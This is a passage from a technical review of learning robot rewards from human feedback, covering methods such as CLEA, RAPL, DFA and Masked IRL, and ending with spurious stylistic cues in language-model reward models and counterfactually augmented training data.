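By December 2026, there seems to have been no direct replication of SIRL and no study of the kind its researchers recommended. Its type of similarity query has spread more widely than the method itself. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also has people pick the two most similar of three items, and *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) has them pick which of two items is closer to a reference. Both use the answers to measure how varied a set of solutions is, for algorithms that search for many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

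The closest successor for learning rewards is CLEA (*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*; Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025). Dennler et al. designed it to avoid separate similarity queries, which they consider a chore unrelated to users' goal of customizing their robot. Twenty-five people chose videos, sounds and head movements for a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. They browsed up to 100 options at a time and tried out the ones that looked interesting. CLEA treats any two options a person tried as alike and any option they ignored as the odd one out. It also treats any two ignored options as alike and any tried option as the odd one out. It uses the same two-anchor loss as SIRL.

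This produces many triplets. Someone who tries five of 100 options provides 23,275 possible ones, but 22,325 of them pair two ignored options. The loss pulls those two together even though a person may have ignored them for different reasons, such as a siren because it is loud and a lullaby because it is slow. Trying an option also reflects interest, not just similarity, so CLEA depends more on the person's preferences than SIRL does.

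Dennler and colleagues tested the features on 42 other people, who ranked sets of five behaviors. Combining CLEA with an autoencoder predicted held-out choices best for videos and sounds. For head movements, an untrained random encoder tied for first. A second test measured how quickly a weighted sum of the features came to match a person's favorite. A method that included CLEA was best in 13 of 15 combinations of behavior type and encoding size. Participants ranked behaviors by their own preferences, so this study avoids the problem of supplied features. However, it did not include SIRL, so it doesn't show which kind of triplet yields the better encoder.

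In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) returned to the swarm problem with an encoder trained without human labels to give two randomly cropped and rotated copies of the same video similar encodings. A search for new behaviors using this encoder found 2.6 distinct kinds on average, against 2.0 with the earlier triplet method, which relied on human answers, and 1.6 with features written by experts. The triplet method never found swarms that spread out, though it found circling swarms more often. The ranking is tentative because these are averages of three runs, but cropping and rotation are easy to apply, and they suit swarms because a rotated cluster is still a cluster.

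Other work has moved back toward features that people can name. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, who include SIRL's first author, ask people about one named feature at a time. Participants' ratings of the result improved up to about 50 queries per feature and then leveled off. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a user corrects the robot in ordinary language and a language model edits the robot's list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance to the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant bowl from the list.

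FLEX's tests show that adding features isn't always enough. An older method that can only add features reached the best possible reward when a feature was missing, but scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, on a scale where 1 is the best trajectory and 0 the worst. Similarity queries could in principle widen the feature too, if a person marks a trip that avoids a laptop as similar to one that avoids a tablet, but this requires a tablet in the scene. Telling the system in a sentence is faster when the user knows what went wrong and can describe it.

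## Training a robot's visual encoder on ranked videos

SIRL's encoder received joint angles and object positions as numbers. A robot in someone's kitchen usually has camera images instead, and an encoder can learn to encode colors, shadows and the look of the robot's arm as easily as anything a person cares about. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder with a method called RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning). A person ranks three videos from best to worst, and RAPL uses this feedback only to train the encoder, not a separate reward network. It then computes the reward by comparing the robot's video with a video of behavior the person likes.

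### Closeness in reward

Tian and colleagues describe an encoder by the triplets it satisfies. If d is a distance between two encoded videos, the set for encoder φ is

$$S_\phi = \big\{(i, j, k) : d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_j)) < d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_k))\big\}$$

where each o is a video. The robot's encoder is aligned with the person's representation to the extent that their two sets agree. As in ordinal embedding, rotating or evenly enlarging the representation changes nothing.

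Nobody can list the person's set, so RAPL samples it through rankings. If the person ranks video i above j and j above k, RAPL takes the best video as the anchor and records that i is closer to j than to k. It then trains the encoder to make such records probable:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) \approx \frac{e^{-d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_j))}}{e^{-d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_j))} + e^{-d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_k))}}$$

This is the formula of stochastic triplet embedding with a different distance. The record is always correct if "close" means close in reward. With rewards of 5, 3 and 0, for example, the best video is 2 away from the second and 5 away from the third. The middle video would not work as the anchor, because the ranking doesn't determine which of the other two is closer to it. Rewards of 5, 3, 0 and 5, 1, 0 produce the same ranking, but the middle video is closer to the best one in the first case and to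 the worst one in the second.

Asking about similarity can produce the opposite triplet. Suppose again that the reward for carrying coffee is the negative sum of two features, nearness to the laptop and tilt.

| Trip | Features (nearness, tilt) | Reward | Squared distance from the first trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Tilted | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 | 2.21 |
| Over the laptop and tilted | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 |

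Someone judging similarity should say that the first trip is closer to the third, since both pass over the laptop. But if people rank the trips by preference, they put them in the order shown, so RAPL records the first as closer to the second.

Ranking has the advantage of leaving out features the person notices but doesn't care about. For example, a thirsty person ranking Goodman's three glasses puts the acid last, even though it looks like water. A ranking of three videos also has six possible outcomes, so it can convey up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for choosing the most similar pair.

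A drawback is that the triplets depend on one person's priorities. Two people with opposite tastes in cup height can still share an encoder. One says that a low trip is closer to a middling trip than to a high one, the other says that a high trip is closer to the middling one than to a low one, and both are true of height. But people who care about different features contradict each other. Someone who cares only about the laptop wants a careful trip encoded near one that tilts the cup, while someone who cares only about tilt wants it encoded near one that passes over the laptop. If both people notice both features, their similarity judgments could still agree.

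A ranking also doesn't record why people preferred one video to another. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out that when one attempt is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which is better overall. They let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two videos on each. Across six tasks, the resulting policies beat those trained on success labels or single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. This method captures some of the reasons that a ranking omits, but only those that people can put into words.

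### Matching the frames of two videos

RAPL measures the distance between two videos with *optimal transport*, the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. The Wasserstein distance in bisimulation is that lowest cost. RAPL treats each video's frames as a distribution, and the cost of matching two frames is the distance between their encodings, such as the cosine distance.

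Suppose a preferred video shows a robot pushing two objects together to a goal, in three frames. Another robot starts the same way but leaves one object behind. The costs might be:

| | Preferred frame 1 | Preferred frame 2 | Preferred frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Robot frame 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each frame carries a weight of 1/3. A *transport plan* μ is a table of the same shape that records how much weight goes from each robot frame to each preferred frame, so each row and column must add up to 1/3. Putting 1/9 in every cell gives a transport cost of 5.3/9 ≈ 0.59. The lowest-cost plan puts 1/3 in each cell on the diagonal, and its cost, (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.30, is the distance between the videos. Finding the exact solution for long videos takes a lot of computation, so Tian and colleagues use the Sinkhorn algorithm,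 which quickly solves a version of the problem that slightly favors spread-out plans.

The same plan provides a reward for each frame t of the robot's video:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o^+_{t'})\big)\, \mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Here o⁺ is the preferred video, c is the cost and μ* is the best plan. The three robot frames receive rewards of −0.03, −0.07 and −0.20, with the largest penalty for the frame where an object is missing. In the experiments, the robot had ten expert videos and always used the one closest to its own video.

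This rule ignores the order of the frames. Playing the robot's video backward only reorders the rows of the table, and the rewards still add up to −0.30. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes this problem and also that a frame's reward depends on what happens later. If the third robot frame had costs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 instead, the best plan would match it to preferred frame 2. Robot frame 2 would then have to match preferred frame 3, and its reward would fall from −0.07 to −0.23 although the frame had not changed.

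Fu and colleagues allow matches only between frames at similar points in the two videos. On nine simulated manipulation tasks, this raised average success to 61.1%, from 35.5% for the better of two versions without this restriction. The restriction assumes that both videos run at the same speed. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, sped up the last four-fifths of each demonstration by five to ten times. Policies then earned 11% of the expert's return with the restricted matching and 4% with plain optimal transport. Policies earned 50% with Huey, Wang and colleagues' own reward, which measures whether the robot has reached the demonstrated stages in the right order.

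Both studies used standard image encoders without preference training, so they expose a weakness in the reward rule but don't test RAPL's encoder. The weakness probably mattered little in Tian and colleagues' simulations, where the true reward was itself computed frame by frame, but it would matter to a user who wants the glasses put away before the plates.

### Pushing objects together

All the preference feedback in the 2023 study came from a program that simulated a person by ranking videos according to a known reward. In the grouping tasks, that reward was the negative sum of two distances, the distance from the goal to the farther object and the distance between the two objects. The researchers also picked videos whose rewards were spread about evenly, which is possible only if the reward is known.

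The encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard network already trained to classify photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its last layer with a 32-output layer and trained only that layer, on 150 ranked triplets. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning. The policies received exact positions as input, and only the reward came from images, so differences in performance reflect the reward.

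One baseline for RAPL was a direct reward model, which learned to predict a number for each image from the same 150 rankings. Another, temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), trained an encoder on 500 demonstrations by matching frames at the same stage of the task.

In X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional environment, the robot using RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time when it had to keep out of a forbidden zone and about 60% when it had to push objects together. These rates were comparable to those with the true reward. The direct reward model also performed fairly well. TCC gave high rewards to videos in which the robot made progress but violated the person's preference.

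The gap widened in a realistic simulation of a Franka robot arm that had to push two objects together. The policy trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, again close to the policy trained on the true reward. No baseline got much above 10%. Several baselines used the same transport reward with other encoders, including ones pretrained on large video collections, so the transport reward alone doesn't explain RAPL's success. With fewer rankings, RAPL's success rate fell to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the direct reward model's data to 300 rankings improved its performance, but it remained far behind RAPL.

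The researchers also computed *Spearman's correlation* between each learned reward and the true reward over 100 videos. This measure compares only the order of the values and equals 1 when the orders match exactly.

| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport, MVP encoder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
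| Transport, MVP fine-tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport, ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport, R3M encoder | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

RAPL had both the rankings and the ten expert videos, while the direct reward model had only the rankings and the transport baselines had only videos. Some of RAPL's lead over the direct model could therefore come from the expert videos, which show the robot frame by frame what success looks like. A fairer way to test the triplet loss would be to train an encoder with the ordinary preference loss and then use it in the transport reward. The study didn't include this test or SIRL.

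The clutter task added objects that the person didn't care about. The table held red, green and blue objects, and the blue ones matched the color of the goal region. The arm had to push two rectangular blocks together to the goal and leave four cubes alone, whatever their colors. The robot succeeded about 65% of the time with RAPL, similar to its success rate with the true reward, while the baselines again reached only about 10% at best. Heat maps from the simpler grouping task fit this result, with the RAPL encoder responding mainly to the objects and the goal, and the direct model's encoder responding to the arm and the background.

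This is good evidence that RAPL can learn shape when color also varies, but weaker evidence that it would not rely on a planted cue, such as rectangular blocks that are always red in the ranked videos. Tian and colleagues ran no test like Hwang and colleagues' color swap.

### From one robot body to another

Tian and colleagues then trained the encoder on videos of one robot and used the resulting reward to train another. In X-Magical, the videos showed a short stick pushing objects. The learner was a gripper in the avoidance task and a medium-length stick in the grouping task. For manipulation, the videos showed the Franka arm and the learner was a Kuka arm.

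In each case, success rates were comparable to those from training with the true reward, while most baselines stayed near zero. The medium stick succeeded at grouping about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick. The medium stick is better at holding objects together, and the learned reward let it benefit from that. A reward that depended on looking like the short stick would have penalized the medium stick.

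For the Kuka arm, the preferred video still showed a Franka, so the arms could never match. The transfer works to the extent that the encoder ignores the arm and responds to the objects. The drop in correlation from 0.59 to 0.47 suggests it doesn't completely ignore the arm.

### Twenty rankings from a real person

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, applied RAPL to a real Franka arm with real human feedback. For each of three tasks, they trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included both good and bad behavior. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, lift a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the contents, and hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl.

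Trial and error on a real robot is slow, so the researchers used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of motions, making the better motion more likely relative to the original policy. DPO needs many pairs, but collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. The user instead ranked only 20 videos or sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from those rankings, and the researchers used that reward to generate 200 more rankings for DPO. The user then judged the robot's behavior as good or bad in 15 new arrangements of each task.

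| Source of the rankings for DPO | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward model, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each score is the share of trials with acceptable behavior. RAPL and the policy trained on 100 human rankings both averaged 0.67. With 15 trials per cell, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials, so RAPL's lead over the direct model trained on 60 rankings, which averaged 0.50, could be partly luck. Its lead over the direct model trained on the same 20 rankings as RAPL, which averaged 0.27, is too large to be explained by luck. For the chips, transport with the TCC encoder used no preference feedback and scored 0.6, nearly as high as RAPL.

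These results show that the method works with a real person's rankings, which the simulations could not test, but they don't show whether it works for many people. The same user ranked the videos and judged the robot, and all three preferences concern where the gripper touches an object or how it lets go, which are easy to see in a video.

### Later work

By late 2026, most research on robot rewards had turned to general models that read an instruction and judge any task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and mentions RAPL among the earlier approaches. One of the newer models, *Robometer* (2026), compares whole videos to predict which is better and estimates progress and success. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, the best could rank complete attempts well enough to select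 among them. Within an attempt, however, scores followed how far along the run was more closely than they followed the actual state of the task.

Pretrained video models have also reduced the need to train an encoder on each person's rankings. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) leave such a model unchanged and use optimal transport to match clips instead of frames. A new clip that matches mostly with clips the person preferred is labeled as preferred over one that matches mostly with clips the person rejected. Ten labeled pairs could be used to label thousands of others. Average success on four simulated manipulation tasks rose from 31.0% with the ten labels alone to 67.6%, and changes to lighting, textures and background did little harm.

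Differences between the tasks may explain why ready-made encoders failed in Tian and colleagues' experiments but not in Luu and colleagues'. Luu and colleagues mostly tested standard goals, such as opening a door, with labels computed from the task's own reward. Tian and colleagues tested preferences about how to reach a goal, which a general-purpose encoder is less likely to represent. Luu and colleagues also found that video models usually worked better than single-image encoders, such as the R3M encoder in the table above.

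Tian and colleagues left learning from several people's feedback to future work. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method, PREC, that trains one encoder on the whole population and then sorts people into a few clusters, each with its own reward model. This lets the same features be weighted differently for different clusters without a separate reward model for every user.

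## Asking people which changes to a scene should not matter

RAPL's encoder had to learn from 150 rankings that the color of the blocks didn't matter. A person could tell the robot this in one word if it asked about color, but a robot could ask many questions, and it is hard to pick the right one. In Peng and colleagues' Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation method (DFA), when the robot fails, a program looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot succeed, and the user says whether that change should matter.

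### An edit chosen for its effect

A counterfactual example changes only one thing about a scene, such as making a mug ceramic instead of glass while leaving it in the same place in the same kitchen. Peng and colleagues take the idea of a *minimal edit* from image classification, where researchers look for the smallest edit to an image's features that changes the classifier's output. A robot's output is a sequence of actions, and the change of interest is from failure to success.

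Random augmentation also makes edited copies, but the person who sets it up decides in advance that the edits are harmless, and nobody checks how each one affects the robot's behavior. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* calls such alterations context-agnostic. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a person marks the relevant regions and the program alters only the rest. It blurs them because blurring adds no new information, whereas black patches, a common alternative, could mislead the agent in the study's taxi game, where a black square marks the destination. With a minimal edit, the computer first finds a change that alters what the policy does, and a person then decides whether that change should matter.

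The same edit also explains the failure, but it doesn't show whether the changed feature should matter. If the robot crashes when the mug is glass and succeeds when it is ceramic, the material caused the crash, but whether the material *should* affect the task depends on the mug's owner. Peng (2023), in *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, distinguishes robots that fail because they have not inferred the user's reward from robots that fail because they don't know how to act in an unfamiliar state. Both failures can look the same to an observer, for example when the robot's arm hits a coffee table.

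### Following the glass mug through the method

A user tells a factory-trained robot to get "my mug". The robot was trained on ceramic and metal mugs, but this one is glass, and the arm crashes into the coffee table. The user reports the failure and demonstrates the task once, which gives the program a list of correct actions, aʰ₁ to aʰ_T.

The program also has a description of the scene, Φ(s), which records whether each object is present and gives the value of each of its *concepts*, such as color or material. An image editor can render a new picture from an altered description. The program alters the description of the starting scene s′₀, renders the result s₀ᶜᶠ, runs the unchanged policy there and records its actions aᶜᶠ. It searches for the alteration Δφ that solves

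$$\min_{\Delta\phi} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s'_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^h| < \epsilon \;\text{ for every step } t$$

The sum counts how many concepts j of objects i have changed. The condition requires the policy's actions in the edited scene to stay within ε of the user's.

Suppose that at the critical step the user moves the arm 4 cm left to clear the table, and that ε is 0.5 cm (both numbers are invented).

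| Edit to the scene | Concepts changed | Policy's move to the left | Within 0.5 cm of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 cm | No |
| Mug is blue | 1 | 0.2 cm | No |
| Mug is ceramic | 1 | 3.8 cm | Yes |
| Mug is ceramic and blue | 2 | 3.9 cm | Yes |

The program chooses the ceramic mug because it needs only one edit. Changing the color as well matches the demonstration slightly better, but the second edit is unnecessary. A metal mug would probably pass the test too, so the solution may not be unique. The user therefore sees the failed and successful runs, along with the concept the program has identified, and checks the diagnosis.

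The program then asks whether the material is relevant to the task. If the user says no, it re-renders the demonstration once for each material on its list, keeps the user's actions, and fine-tunes the policy on the resulting demonstrations by supervised learning.

Suppose another user wants the glass mug in particular, for iced coffee. She gives the same demonstration and the search finds the same edit, but she answers that the material matters. The program therefore makes no copies and fine-tunes on her single demonstration. If it had made copies anyway, the robot would have learned to fetch a ceramic mug just as readily.

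The search accepts an edit only if the policy's actions then match the user's step by step, which is stricter than requiring the policy to succeed. If the user steers left around the table and the policy would have steered right, no edit passes, although both routes reach the mug. Peng and colleagues mention that a distance between whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step comparison. That might allow for differences in timing, but probably not for a route around the other side of the table.

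### Twenty people, twelve tasks

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated environments. In 2D Navigation, an agent goes to a colored goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Color is the only concept in both environments and has four main values. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another, and objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colors. They made the trained policies fail by changing an object, adding a distracting one, or changing something outside the concept list, such as the goal's location.

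In a pilot to see whether people need help at all, five participants watched failures in VIMA and named the relevant concepts without seeing any counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two named too many concepts. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, they included the colors of both objects because they weren't sure how color would affect the robot. The other three named too few. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they chose the goal's color but forgot that its shape mattered too, since the goal could have been something other than a pan.

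In the main study, 20 people each responded to 12 tasks. They watched the robot fail, named the concepts they thought caused the failure, and said whether those concepts should matter for the stated goal. In all three environments, they identified the changed concept significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual (p < 0.001 in each). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most concepts.

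It is unclear whether the same people answered with and without counterfactuals. Peng and colleagues call the experiment between-subject, which would mean separate groups, but they also describe participants judging a task from the failed run alone, then seeing a counterfactual and answering the questions again. The number of responses fits separate groups better, since 20 people answering 12 tasks twice would give 480, unless the researchers counted each pair of answers as one. If everyone did both, the counterfactual always came second, so part of the gain may come from seeing the same task again. In either case, the chi-squared test assumes independent answers, but each person gave several, so the true p-values are probably larger.

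The algorithm doesn't need people to identify the changed concept, because it has already found the edit before it shows them a counterfactual. High accuracy on that task mostly means that people can spot the difference between two clips. The algorithm can't determine whether the difference should matter, and the evidence on how well people can is a single accuracy figure. When the goal named a concept, such as going to the *blue* object, participants correctly rejected a counterfactual with a red object 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly from those they gave when the goal was broad (p < 0.001), so they weren't accepting every proposed edit.

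The other 21% are a concern because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. A user who wrongly calls a concept relevant loses some extra training data, while one who wrongly calls color irrelevant in VIMA adds demonstrations in 80 wrong colors to the one in the right color. Participants made these mistakes even though they could see the stated goal. The researchers had also assigned the goals, so the study can't show how well people judge their own preferences when they leave them out of the instruction, as with the glass mug.

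To measure the effect on the robot, the researchers fine-tuned policies on demonstrations augmented in four ways: across all concepts at random, with guidance from people who had not seen counterfactuals, with guidance from people who had, and with perfect answers. They tested each policy on ten new tasks with the same intended reward, and more accurate guidance led to better policies. For the two human groups, they augmented the correct concept as often as people in that group had been right, and a random one otherwise, instead of using each participant's own answers. The comparison therefore shows that copying a demonstration across the right concept works better than copying it across a wrong one, and the ranking of the two human groups follows from their accuracy.

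### What has to exist beforehand

DFA still depends on a designer's list of concepts and a way to edit them. Peng and colleagues assume only that the list covers some of the causes of failure. If the cause is not on the list, as with a moved goal, even a correct search finds nothing, and the user has to go back to giving more demonstrations.

The search is slow because the program tries edits one after another, and for each edit it must render a scene and run the policy in it. A VIMA scene with two objects allows 216 edits that change a single shape or color, and 16,144 that change two. The researchers shortened the search by first removing whole objects to see whether the behavior changed, and they gave the program privileged information about the order in which to try objects. They suggest that gradient descent, or knowledge of which concepts usually matter for a type of task, could replace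 the exhaustive search.

The labels are also coarse. Calling color irrelevant makes the program copy the demonstration across all 81 colors, so a user who would accept blue or green but not red cannot express that. Asking about each color separately would solve this but add up to 80 questions, about as many queries as SIRL's participants answered to train an encoder for every later preference.

### Using the same labels for a reward model

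DFA adapts a policy and never learns a reward, but the user's answer would also be useful to a reward learner. "The material doesn't matter" states an invariance, which the learner could enforce with the same squared penalty that a designer might use for color. This amounts to training on a tie label. "The material matters" is a weaker answer because it implies that the rewards can differ but not which one is higher, so the learner would still need a preference query.

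The program would also have to search for the smallest edit that changes the predicted reward by more than some threshold, instead of one that changes the robot's actions. In the toy box example, a reward model with weights of 0.5 on size and 0.5 on redness gives a large red box a reward of 1 and the same box painted blue a reward of 0.5. The search would find this repainting as a single edit, and the person would answer that the blue box is just as good.

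*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses irrelevance labels to generate extra comparisons. Suppose a person prefers item (0, 1) to item (10, 2) and says that only the first feature mattered, perhaps because it measures how poisonous a mushroom is. The method swaps the values of the second feature and adds the comparison (0, 2) over (10, 1). On the original comparison, weights of (−0.1, 0) and (0, −1) both have a loss of 0.31. On the swapped one, the first still has a loss of 0.31, but the second, which relies on the irrelevant feature, has a loss of 1.31. With k irrelevant features there are 2ᵏ − 1 such swaps, so five irrelevant features turn one answer into 32 comparisons, including the original.

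That method treats every feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant. In DFA's pilot, three of the five participants left out concepts that mattered, which is a reason to be wary of this. Asking explicitly about one visible change is slower but doesn't depend on what the person thinks to mention.

There is direct evidence that an equality constraint can make a reward model more robust. In the experiments with colored cubes, Hwang and colleagues split the reward of each trajectory τ into a part r∥, explained by the person's stated reason, and a remainder r⊥. One version of their loss contains the penalty

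$$\big(r_\perp(\tau_A) - r_\perp(\tau_B)\big)^2$$

which pushes the remainder to be the same for both trajectories in a comparison, so that it can't account for the choice. Without this consistency term, average accuracy with swapped colors fell from 87% to 73% when the model learned two tasks, and from 88% to 75% when it learned four. Few labels were necessary. With reasons attached to only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking with swapped colors was 78%, compared with 82% with all the reasons and 54% for a standard model trained on that task. A program wrote the reasons, though, so they were never mistaken.

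The penalty was too strict when the two trajectories differed in several ways that mattered. In the tests with misleading backgrounds, where reasons varied from one comparison to the next, it reached 71% and 76% on the two tasks. A gentler version, which only requires the stated reason to explain more of the preference than the remainder does, did better on both. This should be less of a problem for counterfactual pairs, because the trajectory and its edited copy differ in only one way, which the person has said doesn't matter.

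### Letting a language model decide

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model, instead of a person, which changes to a scene should not matter. (Minyoung Hwang led this work, and Minjune Hwang led the study with the cubes.) Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. Here the demonstrations come with an instruction ℓ, and the method treats the probability of a trajectory τ as proportional to exp(R(τ | ℓ)).

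The robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Its state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. Given "Stay away from the laptop", a language model (GPT-4o) should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop with 1 and everything else with 0. This list of ones and zeros is the mask m, and it enters the loss

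$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j=1}^{19} \big(1 - m^{(j)}\big)\,\Big|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell)\Big|\right]$$

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to its jth entry. Training minimizes the usual IRL loss plus λ times this one.

In the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of the 19 entries, adding noise to entry j changes the reward by |wⱼ|/2 on average. The loss for each state is then half the sum of the absolute weights on the entries marked irrelevant. It pulls those weights toward zero, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the pull, so training can correct mistakes in the mask. Setting the masked entries to zero before the network receives them would rule out such corrections.

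The simulations fit this account. Each simulated person had weights of 1, −1 or 0 on five features, giving 242 possible preferences (3⁵ − 1, excluding all zeros). With perfect masks, both ways of masking beat a baseline that received the instruction but no mask. With the language model's masks, zeroing the entries did badly, especially with more demonstrations, while the masking loss kept its advantage. On average, the baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

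People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away". For these, a second language model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and fills in the missing object. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the instruction probably concerns the laptop. Its answers included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The resulting masks were better but still imperfect:

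| Instruction given to the mask generator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of entries marked relevant that really were, and recall is the share of truly relevant entries that the model marked. When precision is low, some spurious cues go unpenalized, and when recall is low, the penalty falls on something the person cares about. Clarification removed many needless entries, but the model then missed slightly more of the important ones. The researchers trained their reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a single round would usually do somewhat worse.

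For the test on a real Franka arm, two experts guided the robot by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, two for each of 50 preferences in each of 12 object arrangements. The researchers then measured *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing a trajectory according to the learned reward. On preferences not used in training, regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with the language model's masks. The language model's mistakes therefore raised regret by about a third (from 40.6% to 55.2% of the baseline's). According to MIT CSAIL's *Masked IRL* project page, when asked to keep the mug close to the table and away from a person's face, the baseline often failed to do both.

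Masked IRL's learned rewards also varied less than the baseline's when the researchers added noise to irrelevant entries. The loss penalizes this variation, so the result mostly confirms that training worked, rather than giving independent evidence that the rewards are better. The regret figures are more informative, but the robot chose among a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so it could not find the kind of strange, high-scoring behavior that ruined the policies in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

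The greatest weakness is that the method treats anything left out of an instruction as something the person doesn't care about. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" while the robot holds a full cup presumably also wants the cup upright. The mask for that instruction marks all nine orientation entries as irrelevant, so the loss trains the reward to ignore tilt, even if the cup stays upright in every demonstration. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated people's instructions described the features they cared about. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the researchers plan to add cameras, which may give future versions more inputs that could be wrongly ignored.

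The researchers suggest using feedback from people to correct masks. DFA's question would suit this well. A person would see the same trip with the cup tilted and say whether it is just as good. Merker and colleagues found that requesting demonstrations of the features a robot was unsure about recovered the reward significantly better than random queries or passively collecting more demonstrations. They tested this in a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm.

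## Counterfactual pairs and ties in language-model reward models

When a reward model scores text, a language model can both make the counterfactual edits and judge them. Developers train chatbots much as Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots, except that people compare written answers instead of clips. Length, formatting and flattery can become spurious cues, as color did for the toy boxes. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model and found that the scores correlated strongly with length.

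Reward models learn stylistic cues from small imbalances in the comparisons they train on. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The lists may have helped readers, or people who organize their answers may also know more, but the comparisons record only which answer was chosen. Style is also easy to detect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures two stylistic cues by counting characters and paragraph breaks, whereas checking whether an answer is correct can require solving the problem.

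Length isn't always spurious. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them.

### Editing a text until its label changes

Researchers first used counterfactual edits of this kind to train text classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit movie reviews just enough to reverse the verdict, for example by changing "3 stars" to "8 stars". Each film's plot and genre then appear in both a positive and a negative review, so neither predicts the label. The researchers trained a small neural network on the original reviews, the revised ones, or both, and measured its accuracy:

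| Training reviews | Tested on originals | Tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews was barely better than guessing on the revised ones, so it had relied heavily on parts of the text that the editors left unchanged. BERT, a larger network pretrained on a lot of text, lost much less accuracy.

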